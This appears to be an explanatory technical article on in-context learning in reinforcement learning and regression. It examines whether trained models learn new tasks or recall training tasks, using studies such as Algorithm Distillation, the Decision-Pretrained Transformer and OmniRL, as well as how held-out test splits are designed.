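# Testing whether in-context learners acquire new tasks or recall their training tasks

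## What is in-context learning, and why is it hard to tell from memory?

In-context learning is a trained model's improvement on a task that comes only from the input it reads. The model's weights, the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts, do not change. A familiar example is a language model that reads five English words with their French translations and then translates a sixth. Something similar happens in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent acts by trial and error to collect reward. The agent tries actions in a new environment, receives reward for some of them, and does better on later attempts with no change to its weights.

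The term "in-context learning" goes back to Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the OpenAI paper that presented the language model GPT-3. They used it for whatever the model does with the instructions and examples in its prompt. In a footnote, they added that the term leaves open whether the model learns a new task from scratch while it runs or only recognizes patterns from its training. *Task identification* means using the input to work out which training task this is, then doing what training taught for it. *Task learning* means using the input to work out how to act in a task that matches none of the training tasks. Either can produce a good test score, but an agent capable only of identification will fail on tasks its training did not cover.

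### Tasks, policies and context

Formally, a task is a Markov decision process. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a list of seven items:

M = (S, A, P, P₀, R, γ, T)

S is the set of states the environment can be in, and A is the set of actions the agent can take. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and these probabilities are the task's dynamics. P₀ gives the probability of each starting state, and R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. T is the number of steps in an episode, after which the environment resets.

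Dark Room, a toy environment used throughout this literature, is a small example. In the version used in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023), the room is a 10 × 10 grid, and one cell is the goal, which the agent cannot see. The state is the agent's position. The agent can move one cell up, down, left or right, or stay where it is. It earns a reward of 1 for each step on the goal and 0 otherwise, and an episode lasts 100 steps. Moving the goal to another cell changes only R, yet the definition counts this as a new task, just as it would if a walking robot replaced the room, because it does not measure *how* new a task is. A parametric variation, which is a test task that differs from a training task in one number, such as the strength of gravity, also counts as a new task.

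A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the discounted sum of the rewards in an episode, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the weights, θ, until the policy earns a high return on one task. An in-context learner has a second input, the context C, so that its policy becomes π(a | s, C; θ). *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the context at step t as the record of everything so far:

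Cₜ = ((s₀, a₀, r₀), …, (sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁))

The record starts empty and grows by one entry per step while θ stays fixed. In Dark Room, it is the only source of information about the goal, since the agent's position doesn't reveal it. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls the rise in performance as the context gets longer "in-context improvement". It also reports the usual hypothesis about the cause, which is that a pass through the network carries out some reinforcement learning algorithm on the context.

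A generalist agent is one network, with one set of weights, that handles many kinds of task. *Vintix* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2025) trained one on 87 tasks, from two-handed manipulation to simulated industrial control. Its successor, *Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026), used 209 training tasks in ten domains and held out 46 more for testing. Neither agent receives a label that names the task, but both get a hint from their input and output layers. Tasks with the same format of observations and actions share an input layer and an output layer, and the researchers select the matching pair. The hint reveals little in the manipulation benchmark Meta-World, where 45 training tasks share one format. When a format belongs to a single robot body, the hint reveals a good deal, so the agent has less to infer from the context.

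### Three ways to train an in-context learner

Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent by reinforcement across many tasks so that it learns new ones quickly. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, did this with a recurrent neural network, which carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. At every step the network takes in the current state, the last action, the last reward and a flag that marks the end of an episode, and outputs an action. Several episodes on the same task form a trial. The hidden state carries over between the episodes of a trial and resets when a new trial brings a new task. The training target is the total discounted reward over the whole trial, so a long search in the first episode is worthwhile if it improves the later ones enough. A review, *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), describes the weights as the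 slow part of this learning and the hidden state as the fast part. In a test on unfamiliar small mazes, the agent's successful runs took an average of 52 steps in the first episode and 39 in the second, although it occasionally lost track of the target and had to search again. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, can replace the recurrent network. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) applies the idea to a language model, training it on games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack and testing it on others, such as Mastermind.

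Algorithm Distillation replaces reward maximisation with imitation. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm from scratch on each of many tasks and saved everything it did, from its first random moves to its final competence. They call such a record a learning history. A transformer then reads a stretch of history that spans several episodes, and its training target is the action that the source algorithm took next. In symbols, training minimises

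L(θ) = −Σ log P(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ; θ)

where hₜ₋₁ is the history up to that point, oₜ is the current observation, and the sum runs over all tasks and steps. Because the recorded behaviour gets better over time, accurate prediction requires the model to produce actions somewhat better than those in its context. Laskin and colleagues checked this with a control that they call Expert Distillation: the same transformer, but with recordings of finished experts only. In most settings that model failed to explore or improve. The length of the context mattered too, and near-optimal learning appeared only once it covered two to four episodes.

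Vintix also uses Algorithm Distillation, but with a shortcut. Real learning histories are hard to collect, so Polubarov and colleagues took a *demonstrator*, the expert policy for a task, and blended its actions with random noise that fades over the course of the record. The returns rise much as they do in a real learning history, but the record involves no search for better actions. A model could predict it by inferring which demonstrator lies under the noise and moving towards that demonstrator's actions, which is closer to identification than to learning.

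The Decision-Pretrained Transformer, from Lee and colleagues, drops the idea of imitating progress. Each training example consists of a query state, a set D of past transitions from one task (state, action, next state, reward), and the action a* that the optimal policy for that task would take in the query state. The transformer reads the first two and has to predict the third. Training minimises

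−Σ log M(a* | s, Dⱼ; θ)

where M is the model's predicted probability, s is the query state and Dⱼ contains the first j transitions, so that the model practises with little evidence as well as with a lot. The transitions can come from a random policy, and for Dark Room they did. Where nobody knows the optimal policy, a good demonstrator can supply the labels, as in Vintix II.

Lee and colleagues also proved that if a model trained with a slightly modified version of this method fits its training distribution exactly, it acts as posterior sampling does. It draws a task at random, in proportion to how probable that task is given the training distribution and the context, and then acts optimally for that task. Taken literally, this describes task identification. Their bound on the agent's losses also gives no guarantee for test tasks that have zero probability under the training distribution.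 Yet in the paper's experiments, the model performed well with reward distributions, goals and dynamics that were absent from training. So either the model departs from the exact-fit assumption in a way that helps it with new tasks, or those tasks were more like the training tasks than they appear.

### Cold start, prompted evaluation and the normalised score

Researchers test these agents in two modes. In a *cold start*, the context starts empty and the agent fills it by acting. When the context reaches its maximum length, the oldest entries drop out. In *prompted evaluation*, the context already holds data from the new task, usually expert demonstrations, when the agent takes its first action. Vintix II supports both modes, and its prompts contain up to 2,500 transitions.

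After a cold start, the agent must find the reward for itself. After an expert demonstration, a high score doesn't rule out plain copying, because the demonstration already shows how to reach the reward. Laskin and colleagues filled the context with behaviour of varying quality, from nearly random to nearly expert, and let two models continue from there. The Expert Distillation model roughly held the level of its prompt, while the Algorithm Distillation model kept improving until it was close to optimal, whatever the starting point. Plain copying can't explain improvement beyond the prompt.

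Raw returns are no use for comparing tasks, because one environment may pay out in single digits and another in thousands. Researchers therefore rescale them:

normalised score = (agent's return − random policy's return) / (demonstrator's return − random policy's return)

A random policy scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1, though an agent can score below 0 or above 1. If a random policy earns 10 on some task and the demonstrator earns 110, an agent that earns 85 scores 0.75. Because the scale depends on the demonstrator, the same agent would score lower against a better one. For a whole domain, Vintix II (Polubarov et al.) reports the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the scores.

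### A goal in a new cell

Lee and colleagues randomly chose 80 of the 100 cells in Dark Room as training goals and kept the other 20 for testing. Later work has kept this split, including *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026). Suppose an agent starts with an empty context and the goal in one of the 20 test cells, and its return rises from zero over the first few episodes.

One agent might raise its return by searching. It sweeps the room until it finds a reward in some cell, and in later episodes it walks straight to that cell and stays. Another agent might have only 80 routes from its training, one for each training goal, and try them in turn. A test cell away from the walls almost always has a training goal next to it (the chance that it has none is about one in a thousand), so one of the routes is likely to cross the new goal eventually. The agent then repeats that route, and its return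 rises too.

In this room, the score distinguishes learning from recall because only the goal cell gives reward. The recalled route crosses the goal and ends on the wrong cell, for a return of about 1, while an agent that stops on the goal can collect more than 80. Given only random transitions as a prompt, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer averaged 61.5 on the held-out goals, so it was clearly not replaying routes to the old ones. If the reward instead increased as the agent got closer to the goal, an agent one cell away would get almost the full reward, and the two agents' scores would be similar.

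Even 61.5 leaves open whether the model learned a new task. Training on 80 goals may have produced a single routine of walking to the cell where the reward was and staying there, with only the coordinates changing for a held-out goal. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (2026) describes the process in roughly these terms, with a policy that first extracts information about the task from the context and then acts on it, for both training and unseen tasks. Whether that counts as learning a task or identifying a member of a known family is partly a matter of definition, but the routine's limits matter in practice. It would be of little use if the goal started to move or the actions changed their effects, unless training had covered such cases too.

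Moeini and colleagues relay a hypothesis that early agents in the RL² line matched the test task to the most similar training tasks and acted as if they were in one of those. Newer agents generalise further, and Moeini and colleagues describe the reason as an open problem.

It helps to use a test on which relying on memory gives the wrong answer. Laskin and colleagues did this with ten-armed bandits, tasks with no states to move between, where each arm has its own unknown chance of a reward. The rewards were mostly under the odd-numbered arms in 95% of the training bandits and mostly under the even-numbered arms in 95% of the test bandits, so an agent that followed its training habits would pull the wrong arms. Algorithm Distillation came close to the performance of the hand-designed algorithm whose histories it had imitated, while RL² and Expert Distillation failed to adapt. *Towards Provable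 Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites this kind of result as an example of performance improving with more context despite the mismatch between training and test. The result is better evidence of learning than reaching a new goal cell in Dark Room, but about one training bandit in twenty paid out mostly under the even arms, so the test tasks were rare in training rather than absent.

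## How does recall differ from learning, and how many training tasks does learning take?

In linear regression, recall and learning each have an exact formula, so researchers can check which one a trained model's predictions are closer to. A task is a hidden list of slopes, w. The context is a series of examples, each with an input x and an output y = w·x + noise, and the model has to predict y for one more x. This is much simpler than control because there are no actions or rewards, but researchers know every training task and can compute what a model would predict if it only recalled them.

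### Two predictors

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, compared trained transformers with two predictors. The recalling predictor treats the M training tasks as the only ones that exist. It weights each by how well it fits the context, and averages them:

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ = exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−Eⱼ / 2σ²)

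This equation expresses task identification. Eᵢ is the sum of training task i's squared errors on the context examples, σ² is the noise variance, and the weights pᵢ add up to 1.

The learning predictor is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that fits slopes to the examples while pulling them slightly towards zero:

ŵ = (XᵀX + (σ²/τ²)I)⁻¹Xᵀy

X holds the inputs, y holds the outputs, I is the identity matrix, and τ² is the variance of the slopes in the task distribution, which Raventós and colleagues set to 1. No training task appears in the formula. If the slopes follow a normal distribution centred on zero, no predictor does better on average across tasks drawn from that distribution.

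Suppose each task has a single slope, and the two training tasks had slopes 1 and 3. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The test task has a slope of 2.4, every x equals 1, and the noise happens to be zero each time, so every y is 2.4. After one example, the squared error is 1.96 for slope 1 and 0.36 for slope 3, so the odds favour slope 3 by about 25 to 1, and the recalling predictor gives 2.92. After four examples, the odds are about 360,000 to 1, and the predictor gives 3.0. Ridge regression estimates the slope as Σxy / (Σx² + σ²/τ²). With τ² = 4, that is 2.4/1.0625 = 2.26 after one example and 9.6/4.0625 = 2.36 after four.

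| Examples in context | Recall, true slope 2.4 | Ridge, true slope 2.4 | Recall, true slope 3 | Ridge, true slope 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.92 | 2.26 | 3.00 | 2.82 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 2.36 | 3.00 | 2.95 |

With more context, the recalling predictor becomes more confident but no more accurate. It converges to the nearest training task, while the ridge regression estimate approaches 2.4.

The last two columns show that recall is better when the test task *is* a training task, especially with little context. No predictor has a lower average error on the training tasks than the recalling predictor, so a model that minimised its training loss perfectly would be that predictor. Similarly, for control, Lee and colleagues proved that an exactly fitted Decision-Pretrained Transformer does posterior sampling. It is therefore somewhat puzzling that trained models ever do anything other than recall.

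### The threshold in regression

Raventós and colleagues gave each task eight slopes, drawn from a normal distribution, and up to 16 examples with a noise variance of 0.25. They trained on a fixed set of M tasks, with M ranging from a handful to about a million. The main model, an eight-layer transformer, trained on 128 million sequences for every M. Each sequence had new inputs and noise, so only the slopes repeated. They then tested the model on the training slopes and on new slopes from the same normal distribution.

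With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the recalling predictor, making near-optimal predictions on the training tasks and poor ones on new tasks. With more training tasks, its predictions moved closer to those of ridge regression, and it did far better on new tasks than the recalling predictor could.

Because this drift is gradual, a threshold has to be defined some other way. Raventós and colleagues kept M fixed and increased the number of training sequences per task. Up to about 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks, the extra training produced more recall. By 2¹⁵ (32,768) tasks, it instead brought the model closer to ridge regression on both training tasks and new ones, even though recall would have given a lower training loss.

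To test whether the transformer was still recalling its training tasks, but imprecisely, they replaced each task in the recalling predictor with a small cloud of similar tasks and chose the cloud size that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this predictor at intermediate numbers of training tasks. They also tested tasks halfway between two training tasks. A model trained on 32 tasks did no better on these than the recalling predictor, one trained on 1,024 did somewhat better, and one trained on 32,768 matched ridge regression.

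The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of slopes doubled, from about 2¹⁴ tasks with eight slopes to 2¹⁶ with 32. A smaller transformer, with four layers, had a threshold between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, and making it deeper or wider raised the threshold. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold but made the predictions worse. So one can conclude little from the number of training tasks without knowing the model's size and how much the tasks can vary.

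### Why a model would learn when recall scores better

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, derived the transition mathematically for linear attention, a simplified transformer layer. Some steps of the derivation are heuristic, and they checked the results against simulations. In their limit the number of slopes, d, goes to infinity, and the number of training tasks, k, grows in proportion to it. They measure recall by the gap g, which is the error on new tasks minus the error on training tasks. Ridge regression has a gap of zero, since it treats both alike. For the trained layer, with very long contexts and very many training sequences,

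g = (1 − k/d)(1 + cρ/(1 + ρ)) if k < d, and g = 0 if k > d

where ρ is the noise variance and c depends on the ratio of training sequences to context length. Without noise, the gap is simply 1 − k/d. This has a natural reading: k random slope vectors cover k of the d possible directions, and the gap equals the share of a new task that lies in the uncovered ones. The recalling predictor's gap closes much more slowly, and the number of tasks it needs grows exponentially with d.

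With eight slopes, a transition at k = d would occur at eight training tasks, but in the experiment it took more than 16,000. The difference probably comes from what each model can compute. Linear attention uses the context only through a few simple sums and has about d² adjustable numbers, so it cannot form the exponential weights of the recalling predictor however long it trains. For it to learn new tasks, the training tasks only have to cover every direction. A full transformer can approximate those weights, so its training tasks must also be too numerous for it to end up recalling them. The small transformer's lower threshold fits this explanation.

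Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the competition as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. Ridge regression is a short program. The recalling predictor has to include a list of all the training tasks, and the list gets longer with every task. They describe a transformer's output as a weighted average of a recalling predictor and a learning predictor, with these log-odds:

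log(p_recall / p_learn) = γN^(1−α)(L_learn − L_recall) − ln 2 · (K_recall^β − K_learn^β)

N is the amount of training. L is a predictor's average loss on the training tasks, and K is its complexity, estimated by compressing its code and data. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to trained models. The first term is recall's advantage in accuracy, which grows with training. The second is recall's extra complexity, which grows with the number of tasks but not with training.

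Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the model is closer to the learning predictor. Later the accuracy term may overtake it, and the model then shifts to recall and gets worse at new tasks. Researchers call this *transience*. The shift comes later when there are more training tasks. Wider networks recalled more, and they had a smaller complexity penalty in the fitted formula.

With three fitted constants, the formula accounted for almost all of the variation in the transformers' regression predictions (mean R² of 0.97). It did similarly well on a classification problem and on estimating the mix of balls in an urn. This is good evidence for the trade-off, but the fit covers only predictions on sequences from training tasks.

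Studies disagree about whether longer training leads to recall when there are many training tasks. Raventós and colleagues found that above the threshold, more training only brings the model closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues report a slow drift towards recall even with many tasks, in which case the threshold would partly reflect when training stopped. However, they show this drift in the urn problem, and under their formula the time until recall takes over can become infinite when the two predictors have nearly equal losses. Raventós and colleagues also trained their small model four times longer and found the threshold in the same place. Either way, below the threshold a model's score on new tasks depends on how long it trained, and a later checkpoint can be worse than an earlier one.

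### New tasks outside the training range

The new tasks in these experiments came from the same distribution as the training tasks. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) tests tasks from outside the training distribution. It places all slope vectors on the surface of a sphere in ten dimensions, so that tasks differ only in direction. The training tasks came from a cap extending to an angle φ from one pole, and the test tasks came from narrow bands at every angle from that pole.

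When φ was below about 120°, the transformers did well inside the cap and worse outside it. From about 120° upwards, they did equally well everywhere, even near the opposite pole, which at 120° is 60° from the closest training task. With noisy outputs, the change came at about 135°. An ideal predictor that assumes every task lies in the cap could not do equally well everywhere, because its estimate never leaves the cap. Transformers trained on caps of 45° or more did better than that predictor near the opposite pole, though far from perfectly.

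Every training sequence in this experiment had a freshly drawn task, so the narrow-cap models failed despite an essentially unlimited number of tasks. Goddard and colleagues then varied both the number of tasks, from 4 to 2,048, and the width of the cap, across 480 models. With few tasks, models failed even on new tasks inside the cap. With more tasks but a narrow cap, they succeeded inside it and failed outside. Success everywhere required many tasks and a wide cap. The boundary between success and failure was diagonal, so the number of tasks and their spread partly compensate for each other.

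A 120° cap covers about 94% of the sphere's surface in ten dimensions, because most of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies near its equator. The transition also stayed near 120° in three dimensions, where the cap covers only 75%, so the covered area can't be the whole explanation. In both cases, the models generalised to the whole task space only after training on tasks drawn from most of it.

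The kind of gap between training and test tasks also matters. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025) proves a result for linear attention trained on tasks from two separate subspaces, such as two different planes. Given a long enough prompt, the error on tasks from subspaces in between falls almost to the level of the noise, although such tasks had zero probability in training. The model can therefore handle new combinations of directions it saw in training. Transformers failed, however, in a test cited by Goddard and colleagues, where the new slope vectors were at right angles to all the training ones. This agrees with the theory of Lu and colleagues, in which training has to cover every direction. For a full transformer, covering every direction is necessary but not enough, because even a narrow cap includes some slope in every direction.

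Adding training tasks can even increase the error if the test tasks vary mainly in directions where the training tasks varied little. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) showed this by extending the linear-attention theory to tasks that vary more in some directions than in others. In this extended theory, part of the error depends on how well the test tasks line up with the training tasks.

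The one-slope example suggests why. Ridge regression with τ² = 4 gave 2.36 after four examples. A model trained on enough tasks to establish that slopes in this direction are almost always close to zero, say with τ² = 0.04, would give 9.6/10.25 = 0.94. Unlike the recalling predictor, it would get closer to 2.4 with more examples, but it would need many.

Letey and colleagues also found cases where the best training tasks are distributed differently from the test tasks. When there are few training tasks, concentrating them on fewer directions can help, because the model then learns those directions well. Their measure of alignment had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the errors of a small nonlinear transformer, although a much simpler measure reached 0.96.

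A model that matches a textbook method on ordinary tests may not be using that method. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) reported that a transformer trained on linear functions stayed close to least squares (ridge regression without the pull towards zero) on several kinds of unusual prompt. In one of them, the 20-dimensional inputs all came from a random ten-dimensional subspace, and the error was 0.036 after ten examples and 0.00057 after 40. That test changed the inputs but not the distribution of tasks. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) instead changed the target values, for a 12-layer transformer trained on problems with 20 equations and five unknowns. Gradient descent, a standard step-by-step algorithm, is robust to such a change, but the transformer's accuracy broke down. The transformer had learned something that works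 over a range of tasks, so it was doing more than recall, but it had not learned a general algorithm.

### OmniRL: the same experiment in control

In control tasks, the ideal learner has no equally simple formula, so the evidence has to come from the difference in performance between training tasks and held-out tasks, and from how that difference changes with the number of training tasks. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest experiment of this kind in *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds*, where they built an agent called OmniRL.

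Wang and colleagues drew their training tasks from AnyMDP, a generator that randomises the dynamics and rewards of small environments with numbered states. To keep the tasks from being trivial, the generator lets the agent move only between states that are close in a hidden ranking, and it makes the most valuable states exponentially hard to reach by chance. Since the generator defines each task completely, they could compute the optimal policy for it. They let policies of varying quality act in the environment and trained the model to predict, at every step, the action the optimal policy would have taken.

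The scaling experiment used four training sets of 128,000 sequences each, from tasks with 16 states and five actions. The sets differed only in how many distinct tasks the sequences came from. The experiment measured the gain from context, 1 − Lₜ/L₀, where L₀ is the model's prediction loss at the start of the context and Lₜ is its loss after t steps.

| Training tasks | Best gain, training tasks | Best gain, unseen tasks | Steps to 80% gain, training tasks | Steps to 80% gain, unseen tasks |
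|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | over 81.0% | 17.9% | 880 | not reached |
| 1,000 | over 65.4% | 38.0% | not reached | not reached |
| 10,000 | at least 86.6% | 84.4% | 2,400 | 3,900 |
| 128,000 | at least 84.5% | at least 84.8% | 5,200 | 5,100 |

For the table entries with "over", Wang and colleagues stopped training because results on unseen tasks had begun to get worse. The gain on training tasks could have risen further with more training, which is probably why the figure for 1,000 tasks looks oddly low.

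The agent trained on 100 tasks needed 880 steps to work out which of them it was in, and it did very badly on new tasks. The agent trained on 128,000 tasks performed equally well and took equally long on training tasks and unseen tasks, so it showed no sign of recall. But it needed almost six times as many steps as the 100-task agent needed on its own training tasks, because telling 100 known tasks apart takes less evidence than working out an unknown one. A test with a short context can therefore favour an agent that recalls, particularly if the test tasks resemble the training tasks.

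In their conference slides, Wang and colleagues describe the change as a switch from task identification to task learning that takes at least 10,000 tasks. In the table, the change looks more gradual. At 10,000 tasks the final gains are almost equal, but the agent still reaches 80% much sooner on tasks from its training, so recall is still helping. Also, 10,000 is just the first of the four settings that worked, so the turning point for these tasks could be anywhere between 1,000 and 10,000. As in regression, the ability to learn new tasks was transient. In the sets with up to 10,000 tasks, performance on unseen tasks peaked and then declined with further training, while performance on training tasks kept improving. The peak came after 2,000 training iterations with 100 tasks and after 72,000 with 10,000 tasks.

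The unseen tasks in this experiment came from the same generator as the training tasks and had the same numbers of states and actions. The experiment measured agreement with the optimal policy's actions, not reward. Wang and colleagues also trained a larger version of OmniRL on tasks with up to 128 states and tested it from a cold start in environments that the generator did not produce. Its best normalised scores were 0.92 in a 10 × 10 Dark Room, 1.00 in the small grid world CliffWalking, and 0.80 in a version of the grid world FrozenLake where the agent slips at random.

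A version trained on tasks from an older random generator, Garnet, scored 0.76, 0.63 and 0.31 in the same three environments. On a pendulum task it scored 0, while the AnyMDP version scored between 0.73 and 0.92, depending on the strength of gravity. The kind of training tasks evidently matters as well as the number. For the transfer to work, Wang and colleagues had to convert the pendulum's continuous observations into 60 numbered states, and they found that the agent needed suitably shaped rewards.

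### When the model can ignore its context

In the regression experiments, the input x contains no information about the slopes, so any useful prediction has to use the examples. In many other collections of tasks, the input does contain information about the task. *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) showed what can happen when the input is enough to identify the task.

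In one experiment, each task is an object, and the model has to predict from a grey-scale image how far the object has turned from its standard position. The context contains images of the same object with the correct angles. With only 50 training objects, the model can learn to recognise each one and store its standard position in the weights, so it doesn't need the context. It then fails on a new object, because it would have to work out the standard position from the context and has never learned to do so.

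Yin and colleagues call this complete memorisation and define it by the condition

I(ŷ; D | x, θ) = 0

I stands for mutual information, D for the examples in the context and θ for the weights. Once the input and the weights are fixed, the prediction ŷ doesn't depend on the context. This is a more extreme failure than recall, because a recalling predictor still uses the context to choose among known tasks.

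A model can completely memorise its training tasks when a single function of the input solves them all. Tasks are *mutually exclusive* when no such function exists. Tasks from Omniglot, a common benchmark of handwritten characters, are normally mutually exclusive because researchers shuffle the labels, so that the same character is class 3 in one task and class 17 in the next. Yin and colleagues gave each character one fixed label instead. With 20 classes and one example of each, a well-known method, MAML, then got 7.8% right on new characters, where guessing would give 5%. A penalty on the information stored in the weights raised this to 83.3%.

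MAML adjusts weights at test time, so it is not strictly in-context learning. But Yin and colleagues found the same failure in conditional neural processes, which keep their weights fixed and read the examples as input. On the rotation task, the penalty cut this method's error from 8.48 to 2.89, while ordinary weight decay reduced it only to 6.86. Models that memorised had lower training error than models that used the context, so the training curve would not have revealed the problem.

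A label that names the task is enough to make a learner recall its training tasks. In a test with sine waves of 20 different amplitudes, both methods learned to infer the amplitude from the examples. When Yin and colleagues added an input that encoded the amplitude, both methods relied on it and did badly on new amplitudes. *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation* (2020) proposes randomly altering the data, instead of changing the training objective, so that the tasks conflict again.

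Training on more tasks doesn't stop a network from recalling them instead of learning, as long as it can recognise each one and has room to store it. Control agents are vulnerable to this because the first observation is enough to tell a maze from a robot arm or a racing game. Vintix has separate input layers for different robot bodies, which creates a milder form of the same problem.

### Twelve games and many levels

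*Generalization to New Sequential Decision Making Tasks with In-Context Learning* (Raparthy, Hambro and colleagues, 2024) used visually rich games of this kind from MiniHack, a set of dungeon puzzles, and Procgen, a set of 16 arcade-style games. It used 12 games from each set for training and four others for testing. The model trained on expert play and then received a few expert demonstrations of the new game in its context, so these are prompted evaluations rather than cold starts.

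The 12 games can't be compared directly with the 10,000, because each game has a huge number of levels with different layouts, and the formal definition counts every level as a separate task. Raparthy and colleagues used 100,000 MiniHack levels for much of their analysis.

A single game can be enough for some transfer. A model trained on 100,000 levels of a MiniHack game about crossing a series of rooms averaged a return of 0.78 when tested on a labyrinth with one demonstration. A model trained on the same levels but with only one episode per training sequence averaged −0.32. Its context had never included another episode of the same level during training, so it wasn't trained to use one. Increasing the number of training games from one to eight to 12 improved results on some of the new games, while others already showed in-context learning with fewer training games. The benefit levelled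 off above a certain number.

Randomness in the environment also helped. When the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of the one it chose, two episodes of the same level were rarely identical, so the agent could no longer succeed just by copying from the context. A model trained with this randomness scored 0.96 on a labyrinth without it, compared with 0.82 for a model trained without randomness. Results varied enough between the three training runs that this difference is only suggestive.

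To check whether their model was only copying the demonstration, Raparthy and colleagues built a lookup table that repeats the demonstrated action whenever the agent is in a state from the demonstration. The model beat this table on the four new MiniHack games, so it did more than copy there. On the Procgen game Plunder, the two performed about equally.

In eight unseen MiniHack games, Raparthy and colleagues also measured how often the model took the demonstrated action in a demonstrated state. In the labyrinth and one memory puzzle, both this agreement and the return were high, which indicates that the model was using its context. In two large mazes, the return was fairly high but the agreement was low. Training had included a smaller maze of the same type, and they conclude that the model was relying on what it had stored in its weights. This is plausible, but an agent that found its own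 good route through a maze would also show low agreement. In two other games, the model followed the demonstration closely but still failed, because one small mistake put it in a state it could not recover from. In the last two, both agreement and return were low.

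## How are tasks held out, and what does each kind of split test?

Raparthy and colleagues tested their model on two large, unseen mazes, but it had trained on a smaller maze of the same type. A good score on a held-out task proves different things depending on how similar the closest training task was. Researchers use "unseen" for everything from a new random seed to a new kind of robot task.

### Settings, training sets and test sets

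Kirk and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe all these splits in the same way. They treat a collection of related environments as one environment with an adjustable setting, c, which can be a random seed, the name of a task or a list of physical parameters. (They call c the "context", but it is unrelated to the context that an agent reads.) The setting stays fixed during an episode and determines the rewards, the dynamics, the starting state and what the agent observes. They assume that the set of available actions is the same for every setting.

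A split then consists of two sets of settings, C_train and C_test. If R(π, C) is the average return of policy π over the settings in C, the generalisation gap is

gap = R(π, C_train) − R(π, C_test)

Kirk and colleagues recommend judging an agent mainly by its test return and using the gap between training and test return as a supplement. A random policy has a gap of about zero, and the size of the gap means little if rewards on the training and test sets aren't comparable.

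An agent whose observation includes c can see which task it is in, so it doesn't need in-context learning to score well.

### New seeds and new goals

In Procgen, a set of arcade-style games, a random seed determines the layout of each level. The standard protocol is to train on 200 levels of a game and test on the full range of levels. An agent that does well has done more than memorise 200 layouts, but it may not have learned anything during the test, because a fixed policy, such as jumping whenever there is a gap ahead, also works on new levels. *Explore-Go* (2024) points out that in several environments from Procgen and from Minigrid, a set of small grid worlds, the tasks differ only in their starting state. If the agent can get from a training start to a test start, it may already have practised from that test start during training.

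OmniRL's unseen tasks were also new draws from the training generator, but each draw changed the dynamics and the rewards. No fixed policy could do well on all of them, so the agent had to use its context. A new seed can therefore be a weak test or a fairly strong one, depending on what the seed controls.

The next, harder kind of split tests a new goal in a known task. *Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of 50 manipulation tasks for one simulated robot arm, uses this split in ML1, its easiest test of in-context adaptation. ML1 uses a single task, which is reaching, pushing, or picking up an object and placing it. The agent trains with 50 random positions of the object and the goal, and the test uses 50 others. By convention, the observation in ML1 leaves out the goal's coordinates (*METTA*, 2026), so the agent has to locate the goal over several episodes.

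Success in ML1 shows that the agent can find a hidden goal using a movement it has already practised. It needs only the goal's position from the context. An agent that could only recall its training tasks could still get part of the way by heading for the nearest training goal. If the goals were spread evenly through a cube, a new one would typically be about a sixth of the cube's width from the nearest of 50 training goals. Meta-World's rewards depend on the distance to the goal, so a near miss still receives some reward, unlike in Dark Room.

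*Task-Aware Virtual Training* (2025) uses stricter versions of ML1 for reaching and pushing. It divides the goal region into 125 boxes, 27 of which form an inner block. In one version, the 50 training goals lie outside the block and the test goals are the centres of the 27 boxes inside it. In the other, the training goals lie inside the block and the test goals are the centres of the 98 boxes outside. An agent that can only aim for the training goals or points between them could get close to the test goals in the first version but would mostly fall short of them in the second.

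### New parameter values and new combinations

The same distinction applies to physical parameters. If an agent trains with gravity at 8 and 12 m/s², a test at 10 is *interpolation* and a test at 15 is *extrapolation*. An agent that recalls its training tasks would use the policy for 8 or 12 in the first test and the policy for 12 in the second. A recalled policy may still score well if the best behaviour changes slowly with gravity, and sometimes a single policy suits the whole range, so the agent doesn't need to adapt.

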